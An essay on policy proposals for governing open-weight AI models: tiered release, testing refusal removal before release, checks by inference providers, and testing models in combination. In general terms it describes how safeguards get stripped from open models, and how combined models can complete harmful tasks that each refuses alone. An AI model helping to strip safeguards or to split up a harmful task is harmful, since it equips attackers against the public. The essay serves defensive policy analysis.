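More than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 opposing a ban on open weights. The main proposals for closing the gaps don't include a general ban, so a company could consistently sign the letter and support all of them. Disagreement would arise over the most capable models, because some proposals would allow only a restricted release of them or none.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models in tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable ones. Most models would remain freely available, but they suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. They don't want to leave the decision to each company, because after OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests in 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without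 presenting comparable evaluations.

That example is also the best argument against tiers. If one capable developer refuses to take part, users can switch to its model, and the careful developers lose business without making anyone much safer. A shared standard would have to bind both American and Chinese companies. A single verified user could also make the weights available to everyone by leaking them.

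A tier based on what a model can do on release day may also be too lenient a year later, when nobody can change it. According to GLM-5.3's model card, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. Z.ai reports ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and writes that the newer model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone with enough skill and computing power could have attempted similar training on the published GLM-5.2.

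Tech Against Terrorism proposes that developers try to remove their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, it says, the right response may be a controlled release or no release. The proposal's weakness is that the result is nearly always predictable, since even tamper-resistant training has not reliably stopped a skilled person from removing refusals. The more useful part of the test comes afterwards, when evaluators measure what the modified model can do. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss took roughly this form, and regulators could ask every developer near the frontier to do the same.

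Another proposal would require inference providers to check customers who run stripped models on a large scale. This fits the hardware limits described earlier, because most users of the largest models have to rent computing power. The rule would also cover paid services that sell access to stripped models. But a customer can rent bare machines instead and load the weights privately. To detect that, the cloud company would have to inspect what its customers run, and hospitals and law firms choose private machines to avoid such inspection. Providers in countries without the rule could also advertise that they don't check customers.

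I would still begin with inference providers, because they already hold accounts and handle the requests. A duty on them would also leave developers free to publish weights, so it conflicts least with the position of the 70 companies. A narrow version would cover only services that knowingly sell access to versions of the most capable models stripped of safeguards, which would spare ordinary cloud customers.

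Jones and colleagues' experiments support testing combinations of models, but this is the hardest proposal to turn into a duty. Pairing each of the 23 open-weight models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot with each of the four closed ones would make 92 pairs, and one more hosted model would add 23. Assigning responsibility is more awkward than running that many tests. If two models complete a harmful task together, each developer can truthfully say that its own model failed or refused alone. A government institute could run the tests because it has no stake in either model, but someone would still have to decide which company should change what. In practice the burden would fall on the hosted provider because it can still change its model.

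The need for urgent rules became harder to doubt in September, when GLM-5.3 built complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. In July, critics of all these measures could fairly cite the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 as a reason to doubt that need. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running an attacker's code, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best hosted models with their safeguards off did so on an average of 20.

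### People beyond the reach of any proposal

None of these proposals covers someone who already has a capable model and enough hardware to run it. Release tiers and pre-release tests come too late for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A duty on inference providers does not affect people who run models on their own machines, and combination tests affect them only when they also need a hosted model. The proposals also don't cover pseudonymous uploaders who remove safeguards from models for others, developers in countries that adopt no rules, or governments that use the models for their own espionage.

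In these cases, safeguards have to come from outside the AI supply chain, from whoever controls something the attacker needs. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity standards for operators of power grids and nuclear facilities. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which model helped write it, and the state can require suppliers by law to screen orders even when it cannot find the model.
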